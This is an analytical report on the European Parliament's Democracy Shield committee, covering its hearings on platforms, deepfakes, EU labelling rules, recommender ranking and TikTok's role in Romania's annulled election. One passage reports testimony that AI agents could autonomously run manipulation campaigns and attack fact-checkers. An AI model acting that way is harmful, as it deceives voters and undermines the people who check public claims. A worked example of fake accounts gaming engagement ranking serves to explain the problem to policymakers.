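# The European Democracy Shield Committee and Online Platforms on AI-Generated Content and Elections

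## The committee, its powers and who appeared before it

The Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS) is a temporary committee of the European Parliament that examines foreign interference in European democracy and the EU's defences against it. Its 33 members first met on 3 February 2025. Much of their work concerns elections and large online platforms, including AI-generated content such as deepfakes (images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person, place or event), political advertising, and recommender systems, which select and order what each user sees. TikTok, Meta, Google and X run the main services at issue. All four have spoken about these services to regulators, other parliaments and the public, but those statements are not testimony to this committee.

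The committee shares its name with a separate strategy paper, the European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, published the paper on 12 November 2025, and the committee's lead author later called it too weak.

### Origins and mandate

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested a democracy shield in May 2024, according to *European democracy shield* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. In July she promised Parliament she would take account of the recommendations of its two earlier committees on foreign interference, INGE 1 and INGE 2. On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a suspected Russian campaign, largely on TikTok. Bentzen calls Romania the first member state to cancel an election because of information manipulation on social media.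 Twelve days after the ruling, Parliament voted to create the committee.

The committee was probably only partly a response to the annulment of Romania's election. It was planned before the annulment, and the founding decision, the European Parliament's *Setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024), does not mention Romania. The recitals focus on Russian disinformation around the war in Ukraine and on pressure against Moldova, Georgia and the Western Balkans.

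The committee's mandate is very broad, with fifteen matters for assessment that include sanctions, cybersecurity and foreign ownership of property. One item is an in-depth evaluation of the responsibility of very large online platforms and their effects on democracy. Another is the use of AI-generated content and deepfakes for foreign interference and disinformation. The mandate does not name recommender systems or political advertising, but the committee could examine both under the items on platforms, covert funding and the fairness of elections.

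Nathalie Loiseau, a French liberal, won the chair with 25 votes to 8 for António Tânger Corrêa of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, according to Agence Europe's *Nathalie Loiseau elected chair of European Parliament’s special committee*. Tânger Corrêa complained of political exclusion, and Armangau (2025) reported similar criticism from other far-right and independent members in *European Parliament's new democracy committee slammed as undemocratic*. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, became rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report.

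Parliament initially gave the committee twelve months. In September 2025, it extended the term to 3 August 2026. Agence Europe's *MEPs extend special committee on ‘European Democracy Shield’ for six months* (2026) reports that Parliament approved another six months on 28 April 2026. This extends the mandate into February 2027.

### What the committee can and cannot do

The committee can invite people, question them and make recommendations. It cannot fine companies, a power that EU platform law gives to the Commission. It also cannot legislate alone. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the full Parliament adopts them together with the Council, where national governments sit. Within Parliament, the committee's recommendations go to the standing committees, which must consider them but don't have to act on them.

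The founding decision also refers to people "invited" to meetings, but gives the committee no power to summon them or penalise them for staying away. Outside that mandate, Parliament can withdraw lobbyists' access badges, as it did with Amazon's in February 2024 after the company had declined to appear before the employment committee. Losing badges makes it harder for a company to lobby in Brussels, but does not legally compel it to attend.

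Outsiders can check who came to the committee's public meetings, because Parliament must publish the minutes and the lists of people who were invited and who attended. The lists show which invited companies stayed away, and a company on neither list was probably never invited. But the rule covers only public meetings, and every witness has the right to testify behind closed doors, so a private exchange with a platform might not appear on either list.

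### The sessions on platforms

Press coverage gives the fullest account of the hearing of 17 February 2025. *When social media puts election integrity at risk* (Bortoletto, 2025) describes presentations on the Romanian and German elections by public bodies and Expert Forum, a Bucharest think tank. Speakers wanted platforms to explain their recommender systems, disclose who funds political advertisements and open their data to researchers. Bortoletto names no company representative at the hearing. Agence Europe's *NGOs and researchers call on EU to have ambition and credible resources* shows the same pattern on 22 April, when the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz spoke of the "capture" of Meta and X by President Trump.

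Two hearings concern the companies most directly, but it remains unclear who attended either. The European Parliament's *Interference via online platforms, algorithmic manipulation, and effects on democracy* (2025) announced that the 20 May hearing would cover the ethical and social responsibilities of technology companies. The Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2025) refers readers to a separate programme for the speakers. On 3 June, the committee discussed the enforcement of EU digital rules and political advertising. The European Parliament's *Proyecto de orden del día* (2025), the Spanish version of the draft agenda, lists this hearing without its witnesses. The *AIG Newsletter 16 June 2025* (2025), from the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), records a discussion of poor transparency and surveillance-based targeting in digital advertising but does not name any participants.

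The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025) lists five contributors to the hearing of 17 July, none from a platform. Victoire Rio, of the campaign group What to Fix, supplied a paper alleging that Meta may have breached EU sanctions by sharing revenue with Russian state media, and a rejoinder titled "What Meta Said, and What We're Saying Back". Meta had evidently replied to her group, which is not the same as answering the committee. What to Fix returned in October for an exchange on online advertising, according to the European Movement's *Weekly European Agenda 13/10/2025* (2025). The European Parliament's *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (2026) is the official programme for the last session in the table, a joint hearing with the civil liberties and constitutional affairs committees.

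| Date | Subject | Speakers on record | TikTok, Meta, Google or X | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2025 | Election integrity in Romania and Germany | VIGINUM (France's agency against foreign digital interference), Expert Forum, BNetzA (German regulator), the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service | None named | Bortoletto |
| 22 April 2025 | Russian hybrid threats | Nina Jankowicz (American Sunlight Project), Alliance4Europe, other researchers and journalists | None named | Agence Europe |
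| 20 May 2025 | Platforms and algorithmic manipulation | In a separate programme | Not established | European Parliament, agenda |
| 3 June 2025 | Digital rules and political advertising | In a separate programme | Not established | European Parliament, agenda |
| 17 July 2025 | Generative AI and democracy | Victoire Rio (What to Fix), Alexis Prokopiev (Make.org), Emily Bender (linguist), Rasťo Kužel (MEMO 98), Grzegorz Lewicki (forecaster) | None listed | European Parliament, hearing page |
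| Week of 13 October 2025 | Online advertising, interference and media resilience | What to Fix | None listed | European Movement |
| 18 March 2026 | Democracy and elections in the AI era (joint hearing) | The three committee chairs (Javier Zarzalejos, Nathalie Loiseau, Sven Simon); Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, rapporteur for a Parliament report on institutional aspects of AI | Not established | European Parliament, programme |

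None of these documents records an invitation to any of the four companies, a refusal or a written reply. For most of these dates, the simpler explanation is that the committee chose to hear researchers and officials, so the lack of records doesn't show that the companies snubbed it. Members of the European Parliament did question TikTok in December 2024, but that was in the internal market committee, before EUDS existed.

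The public record of which platforms appeared is much clearer for other parliaments. When an Irish committee examined online regulation in early 2026, its chairman, Alan Kelly, said publicly that Google, Meta and TikTok had agreed to attend and that X had declined, according to the Irish Examiner's *X snubs TDs and senators as Paris office is raided*. The witness list in the UK House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) names the executives of Meta, X and TikTok who gave evidence on 9 March 2026, nine days before the joint hearing in Brussels.

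### Four sets of rules

The companies have said little that is tied to EUDS, so most of the claims worth testing come from elsewhere. Testing them takes some knowledge of what the law already requires.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each platform must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service, including risks to elections and public debate. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them and submit to an independent audit. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The DSA does not ban false political content as such.

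The AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. People or organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for evident satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

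Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the political advertising regulation, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label and a notice showing who paid, how much, and which election or law it concerns. Advertisers may target people online with personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to that use. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for advertising about a vote in the three months before it.

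The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is voluntary, and companies choose which commitments to accept. It began as a code of practice and became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. This status lets auditors check a signatory's compliance and lets the Commission treat adherence as one sign that a platform is reducing its risks. Google, Meta and TikTok are signatories. X, then called Twitter, left in 2023.

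### Sorting what a company tells a parliament

A company's statement to lawmakers can sound like a concession without adding to its obligations. Readers can test for this by asking what would have changed if the company had said nothing. The examples below come from public announcements and the Code, not from the committee's sessions.

Company announcements sometimes only restate a legal duty. In August 2023 Meta announced that European users could view Reels and Stories without its personalised ranking. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

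Commitments under the Code go further than the law, but a company that repeats one at a hearing is not promising anything new. As signatories, Google, Meta and TikTok have agreed to publish regular reports on how they carry out the Code. Anyone can check whether a report was published, but the companies supply most of the figures in it.

Meta promised in July 2025 to stop carrying political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU that October. No law required it to leave the market, and the promise had a date and an observable result.

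TikTok said that it does not accept paid political advertising, a policy it adopted in 2019. Claims about a platform's own practice are the hardest for outsiders to assess, because what users see may differ from the written rule and the company holds most of the evidence. Expert Forum told the committee on 17 February 2025 that researchers struggle to obtain data that should in theory be public. According to Bortoletto, Expert Forum attributed this to a lack of cooperation from the platforms' owners.

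Loose wording can make it unclear whether a platform's commitment is a DSA duty, a Code measure or a new undertaking. For example, EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, has referred to TikTok's "commitments to uphold election integrity" before a Romanian vote. Without the underlying text, that phrase could mean any of the three.

### The final report

The committee's main product is a report under Tobé's name. According to the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*, his working document of 29 April 2025 proposed a new European centre against foreign information manipulation and interference, meaning deceptive, coordinated activity by or for a foreign actor to influence public debate. The founding decision set a January 2026 deadline for the final report, but the committee was only then considering Tobé's draft.

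The European Parliament's *Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield* page shows that members tabled 1,655 amendments, about fifty per committee seat, and considered them on 17 March 2026. In *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report*, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a civil society network, judged the outcome "significantly strengthened". EPD had lobbied for some of the changes, so its verdict is not neutral.

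The committee adopted the text on 23 June 2026 by 20 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*, 2026). Its proposals include measures on synthetic content, bot-driven interference and fraudulent advertisements. The full Parliament approved the report on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions (Παπαδόπουλος, *Οι προτάσεις του Ευρωπαϊκού Κοινοβουλίου για θωράκιση της δημοκρατίας από ξένες παρεμβάσεις*, 2026).

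The European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2026) for 17 March lists the file as 2025/2069(INI). The suffix denotes an own-initiative report, in which Parliament sets out its position and asks others to act. The vote created no new law, and the report does not bind the Commission or the member states or place any duty on platforms. A recommendation that needs new law can take effect only if the Commission proposes that law and Parliament and the Council agree to it.

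## Deepfakes and other AI-generated content

AI-generated content is any text, image, audio or video that an AI system produced or substantially altered. Much of it is harmless, and some of it is true. Deepfakes are AI-generated content that people could mistake for a genuine image or recording. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, with or without AI. Whether a campaign counts as foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) depends on who is acting and how, so a foreign campaign can qualify even if everything it publishes is accurate.

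These terms overlap, and some cases are hard to place.

| Case | AI-generated | Deepfake | Disinformation | FIMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate publishes an accurate campaign text that AI wrote | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone puts a cloned voice on real footage of a politician | Yes | Yes, if viewers would take the words as genuine | Yes, if the aim is to deceive | Only as part of a coordinated foreign effort |
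| A satirist posts a clearly labelled fake video | Yes | Borderline | No | No |
| An AI persona posts accurate news | Yes | No, unless it imitates a real person | Usually not | Yes, if a foreign actor runs it as part of a coordinated deception |

When a cloned voice is added to real footage, confirming that the footage is authentic won't expose the fake, so someone has to find the original audio. Viewers depend on a label to recognise satire, but anyone can download a labelled clip and repost it without the label.

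A 2026 brief by the European Partnership for Democracy describes accounts that AI operates under an invented persona, and gives Hungary's 2026 election as an example. These accounts are the hardest case, because they deceive readers about who is speaking, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of their posts. A label on each post would show that a machine wrote it, but not who set up the account or why.

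### What the committee heard

The committee took up the subject on 17 July 2025, at its hearing on generative AI and democracy. In announcing the hearing, the European Parliament had already said that the technology makes interference easy and cheap to scale up, so the organisers had largely accepted the threat before the witnesses spoke.

Besides the five contributors on Parliament's page, What to Fix's *The social media environment is no longer what it was* (2025) names Rami Ben Efraim of BNF Group, Lisz Hirn and Christoph Winter, none of them from a platform.

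Rasťo Kužel, of the media-monitoring group MEMO 98, has said that over 80% of countries with competitive elections in 2024 saw AI-related manipulation. Parliament's page has no document from Kužel that gives a source for this figure or defines manipulation. The figure gives a country with one fake clip the same weight as a country with thousands, and it does not measure how many voters saw the material. If it includes parties' open use of AI, "manipulation" is the wrong word for those cases.

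Kužel's analysis of 800,000 posts has a similar problem. Readers can learn little from that total about how common AI content was without knowing which platforms and dates it covered, how he chose the posts and how he identified AI content. A collection built around suspicious accounts, for example, would contain far more AI content than an ordinary user's feed.

Alexis Prokopiev, of the civic technology organisation Make.org, wanted the EU to regulate harmful AI and fund useful AI. According to Make.org's account, he proposed that 10% of the increase in European defence spending go to democratic resilience, citizen participation and ethical AI. He also asked the EU to support tools that help fact-checkers and warn people about false claims in advance. Make.org runs a research project on AI for democracy, so it could benefit from such spending. It asserts that AI content is having a growing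 effect on elections, but gives no measurement in its account.

Winter (2025), who directs the research institute LawAI, called deepfakes "just the beginning" in *Christoph Winter’s remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy*. He expected AI agents, which can act online with little supervision, to be able to run manipulation campaigns and attack fact-checkers at the same time. His main proposal was that developers build agents to refuse any action that would be illegal for a human in the same position, including breaches of election law. He accepted that agents could still carry out much harmful persuasion, because it is legal.

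Winter also asked for more staff at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the largest AI models, so that it could test companies' claims itself. He said that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher about €190 million, more than the office's budget. The staffing proposal seems the stronger of his two. He said that nobody can yet reliably measure how persuasive an AI system is or how readily it breaks the law, so a rule requiring AI agents to follow the law would be hard to enforce without people who can develop those tests.

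The accounts from What to Fix, Make.org and LawAI do not describe the arguments of Emily Bender, Grzegorz Lewicki, Ben Efraim or Hirn. Readers can check those arguments in the session's video recording.

The joint hearing of 18 March 2026 was much shorter. The European Parliament's programme allotted fifteen minutes to three experts and an hour to questions. The experts were Sofia Calabrese of the European Partnership for Democracy, Ines Narciso of the CyberPeace Institute and Juliane Müller of International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections. The programme lists no platform company and does not include the experts' arguments. The European Partnership for Democracy's 2026 brief gives the organisation's views on AI and elections, but it is not Calabrese's testimony.

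### Does AI-generated content affect elections?

The usual case for intervention is that AI makes deceptive content cheap to produce, that this content reaches voters and changes what they believe or how they vote, and that labels reduce the harm. The evidence that AI lowers production costs is fairly good, but the evidence that the content changes votes is poor.

The EU's diplomatic service concluded in March 2025 that generative AI makes it easier and cheaper for hostile actors to create content and automate their work (Bentzen, 2025, *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*). Bentzen gives an example from Moldova, where a hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found dozens of TikTok accounts posting almost nothing but AI-generated content before the September 2025 election. The campaign had links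 to the Russian network Matryoshka. Among other things, it spread claims that the EU was attacking the Orthodox religion and that the election would be cancelled.

In early 2025, another Russia-aligned campaign impersonated more than 80 organisations, in some cases by manipulating the voices of their staff. But some of its videos needed little more than a copied logo and typeface. Deception was already easy without AI, which limits how much AI adds. Bentzen notes that "cheap fakes", made with conventional editing tools, were still more common than deepfakes in elections in 2024, although deepfakes appeared to be increasing.

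AI-generated content appears to have become common. In August 2025, 10% of the fact-checking articles that EDMO tracked concerned AI, after a record rise that summer. Participants at an EDMO event that December, summarised in *Meet the Future of AI* (2026), said that AI-driven disinformation was no longer marginal. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, found AI-generated content in about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts from accounts of the far-right AfD party during Germany's 2025 election.

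None of these figures measures what voters saw. Fact-checkers choose striking or widely shared claims, so their articles are not a random sample. The AfD figure counts posts from the party's own accounts, and a party can use an AI illustration without deceiving anyone about its origin. To measure exposure, researchers would need to know what share of all the political material people viewed was deceptive AI content, and the platforms hold most of the data for calculating it.

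The best-known case of possible influence on votes is Slovakia's 2023 election. Winter told the committee that a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-buying circulated 48 hours before polls opened, too late for fact-checkers but early enough to reach thousands of people. The case shows how a deepfake could matter in a close race, but not that this one did, since many other things influence a vote in its final days and neither Winter nor Bentzen cites an estimate of how many votes the recording changed.

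The survey evidence is also inconclusive. In an October 2024 survey from IE University in Spain, 31% of Europeans said AI had influenced their voting, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the influence could have come from an accurate chatbot answer as easily as from a deepfake. Bentzen also cites research suggesting that generative AI mostly amplifies existing dynamics and that people remain the main drivers.

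Deepfakes can do harm without changing any votes. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Bentzen warns that sexual deepfakes can also deter women from speaking publicly or standing for office. A 2023 report that Bentzen cites classed 98% of deepfake videos online as non-consensual pornography, and 99% of the people targeted were women. This abuse is a better-supported reason to act than the claim that deepfakes swing elections, but it calls for removing the content and supporting victims more than for labels.

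### Labels and the companies' measures

A label appears only if several steps work. The AI tool must mark the file, or the person who posts it must disclose that it is artificial. The mark must survive editing and reposting, and the platform must then detect it and show a label that viewers notice.

Provenance data stored in a file records how the content was made, but it can disappear when a user takes a screenshot or an app compresses the file. A watermark inside the image or sound is harder to remove, but it helps only if the AI tool's developer added one and the platform can read it. People running a covert campaign will avoid tools that mark their output, and they won't disclose that they used AI. Labels are therefore most likely to appear on content from people who weren't trying to deceive.

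Even a label that works may not help much. The European Partnership for Democracy points out that a fake nude image of a candidate still causes damage when it is labelled. Labelling only some AI-generated content could backfire if viewers come to assume that anything unlabelled is real.

All four companies have rules on synthetic media, which they set out in public announcements and policies rather than at the committee's hearings:

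- TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-generated content. In May 2024 it said it would also label uploads automatically when they carried Content Credentials, an industry standard for provenance data.
- Meta said in April 2024 that it would label AI content when it detected industry markers or when the uploader disclosed it. It also said it would stop removing manipulated videos solely for being manipulated, while still removing those that broke other rules, such as its ban on voter interference.
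- Google's YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic or altered content since March 2024, with more prominent labels on sensitive subjects such as elections. Google also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into content from its own AI tools.
- X prohibits deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause harm, and may label or remove it. It also relies on Community Notes, which are corrections and context that users write.

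TikTok's and Meta's 2024 promises to add labels automatically were commitments, because outsiders could check whether the labels appeared. Meta's promise to stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated was also a commitment. The upload rules describe company policy, and TikTok's and YouTube's rules leave much of the work to users.

Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared the companies' 2025 DSA risk reports with earlier ones and found surprisingly little new material on generative AI, except from Google. The discussion of generative AI mostly concerned false depictions of public figures, including in scams, and apps that create fake nude images. Bernard notes that photorealistic synthetic content improved greatly over the same year, so the companies' assessments may have fallen behind the risk.

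TikTok described its measures during the Romanian elections at length and gave more detail on fact-checking. Bernard thinks TikTok probably included the Romanian material to defend itself against accusations that it had allowed Russian influence. Meta kept labels and fact-checking among its measures, but discussed disinformation mainly as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks that mislead people about who is behind them. That approach is better suited to an AI persona that posts accurate news than to a single deepfake from a genuine local account.

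Google stopped using the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" in its report and dropped several passages on its election work. It highlighted its continued policies against misleading information that could pose a serious risk of "egregious harm". Bernard takes this to imply that Google is retreating from enforcement in less serious cases. X largely repeated its previous report and redacted many of its content moderation figures. X also left the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, so it does not have to submit reports under the Code that could provide the missing information.

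Bernard warns that a report may omit existing measures or mention old ones for the first time. The reports therefore can't show whether labels appear when they should. A direct test would be to upload AI-generated files with known markings to each platform and count how many are labelled.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, criticised Facebook for failing to label and remove a viral audio deepfake in which Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging an election. The case shows that Meta's system missed widely shared election content of the kind it is supposed to label, though a single case cannot establish how often this happens.

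### Labelling duties under the AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark the content those systems generate, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the original substantially unchanged. It applies to Google, Meta and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, because they all offer generative AI systems.

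The separate duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover personal, non-professional activity. A political consultancy that fakes a rival's voice has to disclose it, while a private supporter who does the same may not have to. The accurate AI-written campaign text in the table would often need no label, because text under human review and editorial responsibility is exempt.

The Act does not require a platform to read a supplier's mark and show viewers a label. The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses this gap by listing prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures a very large platform may take against systemic risks. But the DSA rules out any general duty to monitor what users post. A platform that misses one deepfake has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate.

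The marking deadline shifted during negotiations to simplify the Act. Parliament voted to give companies until 2 November 2026 to start watermarking, according to eWeek's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Ban Non-Consensual AI Deepfakes in Landslide Decision*. The European Partnership for Democracy says the Act became fully applicable on 2 August 2026, except for its rules on high-risk systems. Both dates have passed. Negotiators also agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban apps that create fake nude images, and companies had until 2 December to comply, according to Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*

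The delayed high-risk rules could matter more for elections than labels. They cover AI systems "intended to be used to influence elections" and require suppliers to assess and manage the risks. The European Partnership for Democracy notes that intent is hard to prove. It wants regulators to apply the high-risk category to microtargeting tools, some recommender systems and chatbots that people consult about elections. The Commission is also preparing guidance on AI in elections, but this will only encourage voluntary commitments from political parties and others.

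### The committee's proposals

The committee's final report of June 2026 calls for more than labelling. According to The Brussels Times, members want synthetic content to be clearly distinguishable from authentic material and want action against malicious deepfakes. They also want the EU to address AI-generated impersonation of news organisations, a call that the publishers' association News Media Europe (2026) welcomed.

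The committee's most contentious idea, as EPD summarizes it, is that freedom of expression belongs to humans and not to machines or software, so it cannot protect "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content) or inauthentic activity. This argument is persuasive for a network of automated accounts posing as citizens, but much weaker for a candidate who uses AI to draft a leaflet or a satirist who uses it to make a video. In those cases a person chose to publish the result, and other people have a right to receive it. A law based on this principle would need to target deception about who is speaking. Otherwise it could remove protection from lawful political speech just because it was made with AI.

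The committee also asks for transparency about the actors behind online content, without abolishing anonymity. Such transparency would address AI personas more directly than a label on each post. But EPD's summary does not explain how a platform could verify that a real person runs an account while protecting the anonymity of activists and journalists.

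## Recommender systems and who gets seen

A deepfake or a network of AI personas can influence voters only if voters see the posts. On TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, whether they do depends heavily on the recommender system. These systems rank posts largely by engagement, measured by how long people watch a post and whether they like, comment on or share it. The same ranking applies to genuine campaign videos, so it can affect an election in which nobody uses AI to deceive.

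### How engagement-based ranking works

The details differ between platforms, but the basic procedure has four steps:

1. The software collects posts that it could show a particular user, usually far more than the user has time to watch.
2. It predicts how the user will react to each post, based on the user's past behaviour and on how other people have reacted.
3. It turns the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first.
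4. It records what the user does next and updates its predictions.

A simple score might be the chance that the user watches to the end, plus twice the chance of a like, plus five times the chance of a share. The company picks these weights. A heavy weight on shares favours posts that people are likely to share, including those they share in anger, even if nobody at the company was thinking about politics when choosing it.

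The last step creates a loop. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's main feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

Fake accounts exploit the second step, because the software treats their reactions as a sign of what real people will like. In an invented example, two candidates post equally appealing videos, and the platform shows each video to 1,000 people. If more than 8% of viewers react, it shows the video to another 20,000 people; if not, to another 2,000. Candidate A's backers run 50 fake accounts, which all watch A's video and react to it.

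| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Real viewers, first round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real reactions, first round | 50 | 50 |
| Fake reactions | 50 | 0 |
| Reaction rate | 100 of 1,050 (9.5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Real viewers, second round | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Real reactions, second round (5%) | 1,000 | 100 |

Fifty fake accounts have gained 18,000 extra real viewers for A. Real people now account for 1,050 of the video's 1,100 reactions, so deleting the fake accounts would barely change the total and would not undo the views. The advantage may not last, though, because A's overall reaction rate has fallen to 5.2%, and a platform that checked the rate again would stop promoting the video unless more fake accounts reacted to it. A platform that ranked by total reactions would keep promoting it.

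### Interest, manipulation and design

One candidate's videos may reach ten times as many people as a rival's because real users find them more interesting, or because outsiders have inflated the figures with fake accounts. The platform may also favour the candidate, either because its ranking weights happen to reward that style of video or because its owner wants the candidate to do well.

The right response depends on the cause. Fake accounts call for better detection, while interference by an owner calls for an investigation of the company. If voters are just interested in a candidate, the authorities have no good reason to reduce that candidate's reach. In practice the causes mix. In the example, fake accounts got the video noticed, real interest supplied nearly all the later reactions, and the platform had chosen the 8% threshold.

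To separate these causes, investigators would need to know which accounts reacted and when, and whether staff had changed the weights. It would also help to see how people respond when the platform shows them both candidates' videos at random.

The committee's session of 17 February 2025 was mainly about manipulation by outsiders. Two weeks earlier, the French agency VIGINUM had published a report on TikTok and the Romanian election. Its head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, was more cautious than the members who wanted to make full use of the DSA against such campaigns. Manaud's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European ‘centre of excellence’* reports that he called the DSA "a formidable lever" but a tool for managing risks, not crises. A duty to reduce risks in advance is little help when a campaign starts spreading rapidly a week before the vote.

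Tomas Tobé, the committee's rapporteur, asked whether the EU needed its own VIGINUM. Brillant replied that each country was responsible for protecting its own public debate, and suggested a European centre to help governments build their own defences. Madalina Voinea of Expert Forum wanted independent researchers to be able to verify what TikTok and X do with data. According to Bortoletto, the German regulator told members that the DSA's tools were "quasi-surgical", but that companies had to remove fake accounts promptly.

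The hearing of 20 May 2025 had a much wider subject. The European Parliament announced that it would cover "algorithmic manipulation" and the amplification of biased narratives. "Algorithmic manipulation" can mean that outsiders trick an algorithm or that a company uses its algorithm to manipulate users, and the announcement did not specify which. According to the Parliament's agenda, Tobé presented his April working document to the committee that afternoon, so the hearing could influence only the later report.

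### The Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Soon afterwards, Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bot networks. The Commission then asked TikTok about its recommender systems, outsiders' access to its data, and how it managed the risk of information manipulation, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs quiz TikTok over compliance with the Digital Services Act*.

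TikTok answered questions in public before Parliament's internal market committee on 3 December. It sent Caroline Greer, its director of public policy and government relations, and Brie Pegum, who led its work on authenticity and transparency. Greer said TikTok had been in touch with the Romanian authorities before the vote. She also said it had 95 Romanian-speaking moderators, more than any other platform, whose work included looking for political advertising, which TikTok bans. In an earlier letter to the Romanian authorities, the company had said it found no evidence of foreign influence, or of a covert influence operation around the election in the previous several weeks.

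Kroet reports in *Lawmakers keep TikTok on watch after clashes over role in Romanian election* that members were not satisfied. They asked for TikTok's election rulebook and for insight into its algorithms. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat, asked how the company identified bots. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked how many of its staff understood the situation in Romania. Laura Ballarín, a Spanish Socialist, said afterwards that TikTok had shown "zero self-criticism" and had not responded to a request to publish its moderators' manuals. Valérie Hayer, who leads the liberal Renew group, called for a hearing with TikTok's chief executive.

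The number of moderators was a weak answer to members who wanted to know why one candidate had reached so many people. Moderators mostly look for posts that break the rules, but an ordinary campaign video breaks no rule on content, even if thousands of fake accounts have pushed it up the rankings.

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round three days after the hearing, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok later that month. VIGINUM's February 2025 report gave the fullest public explanation of Georgescu's reach. According to Bortoletto's summary, a coordinated mix of real and fake interactions made certain topics seem more relevant than they were until they went viral. The article gives an alleged total of more than 300,000, but it is unclear whether this refers to fake accounts or their interactions. VIGINUM also described covert payments to influencers,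 who could have brought him real viewers.

About 9 million of Romania's 19 million people use TikTok, so a campaign on the platform could reach much of the electorate. This potential reach doesn't show how many people changed their vote. VIGINUM named the loss of confidence in the electoral process as one of the main harms.

On 7 April 2025, ahead of the rerun in May, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the internal market committee that TikTok had improved its detection and labelling of political accounts, hired more Romanian-speaking moderators and activated a rapid response system (IEU Monitoring, 2025). The company had also set up a task force on the election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* (2025). The Commission extended its order that TikTok preserve data. None of the changes Virkkunen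 listed altered how much the feed relies on engagement.

In a report that month under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, TikTok said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences during 2024. It had also taken down more than 5,500 election-related items since late October, according to Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. The six networks do not necessarily contradict TikTok's earlier denial, because the letter covered only several weeks and the report covered a whole year. TikTok could also have found some of the networks after it wrote the letter. To tell whether the denial was wrong, outsiders would need to know when each network was active and when TikTok detected it.

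The proceedings were still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that TikTok risked a fine. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), he said the Commission had needed to examine the Romanian evidence before acting, and that other European elections could provide more evidence about how platforms behave. Almost two years on, the Commission had not found TikTok in breach over the election. The delay supports Brillant's point that the Act is a poor tool for a crisis.

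### Measuring who gets promoted

Researchers have tried to measure political bias in feeds from the outside. Geese cites several such studies in *Online platforms, Foreign Interference and the Spread of Disinformation*, a press handout written after the US government published its National Security Strategy on 5 December 2025. One is a set of tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which reported that TikTok pushed multiple times more far-right content to users ahead of a Romanian election. Another examined X before Poland's 2025 presidential election. By her account, X suppressed the Christian Democrats and the conservative PiS party and boosted the far-right Konfederacja.

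She gives no sample size for the Romanian or Polish work and includes no reply from TikTok or X, so readers cannot judge from her summary how precise the results are or whether the companies had a good answer to them.

Global Witness used test accounts, a method in which researchers open new accounts, follow a fixed routine and count what the feed recommends. A new account has no history, so its owner's past interests can't explain a skewed feed, but other people's behaviour still can. If far-right videos were getting more reactions across Romania, from real supporters or from bots, a neutral ranking formula would recommend them more often to a new account too. The tests are therefore good evidence that a new user could see a skewed feed, but poor evidence of what caused the skew.

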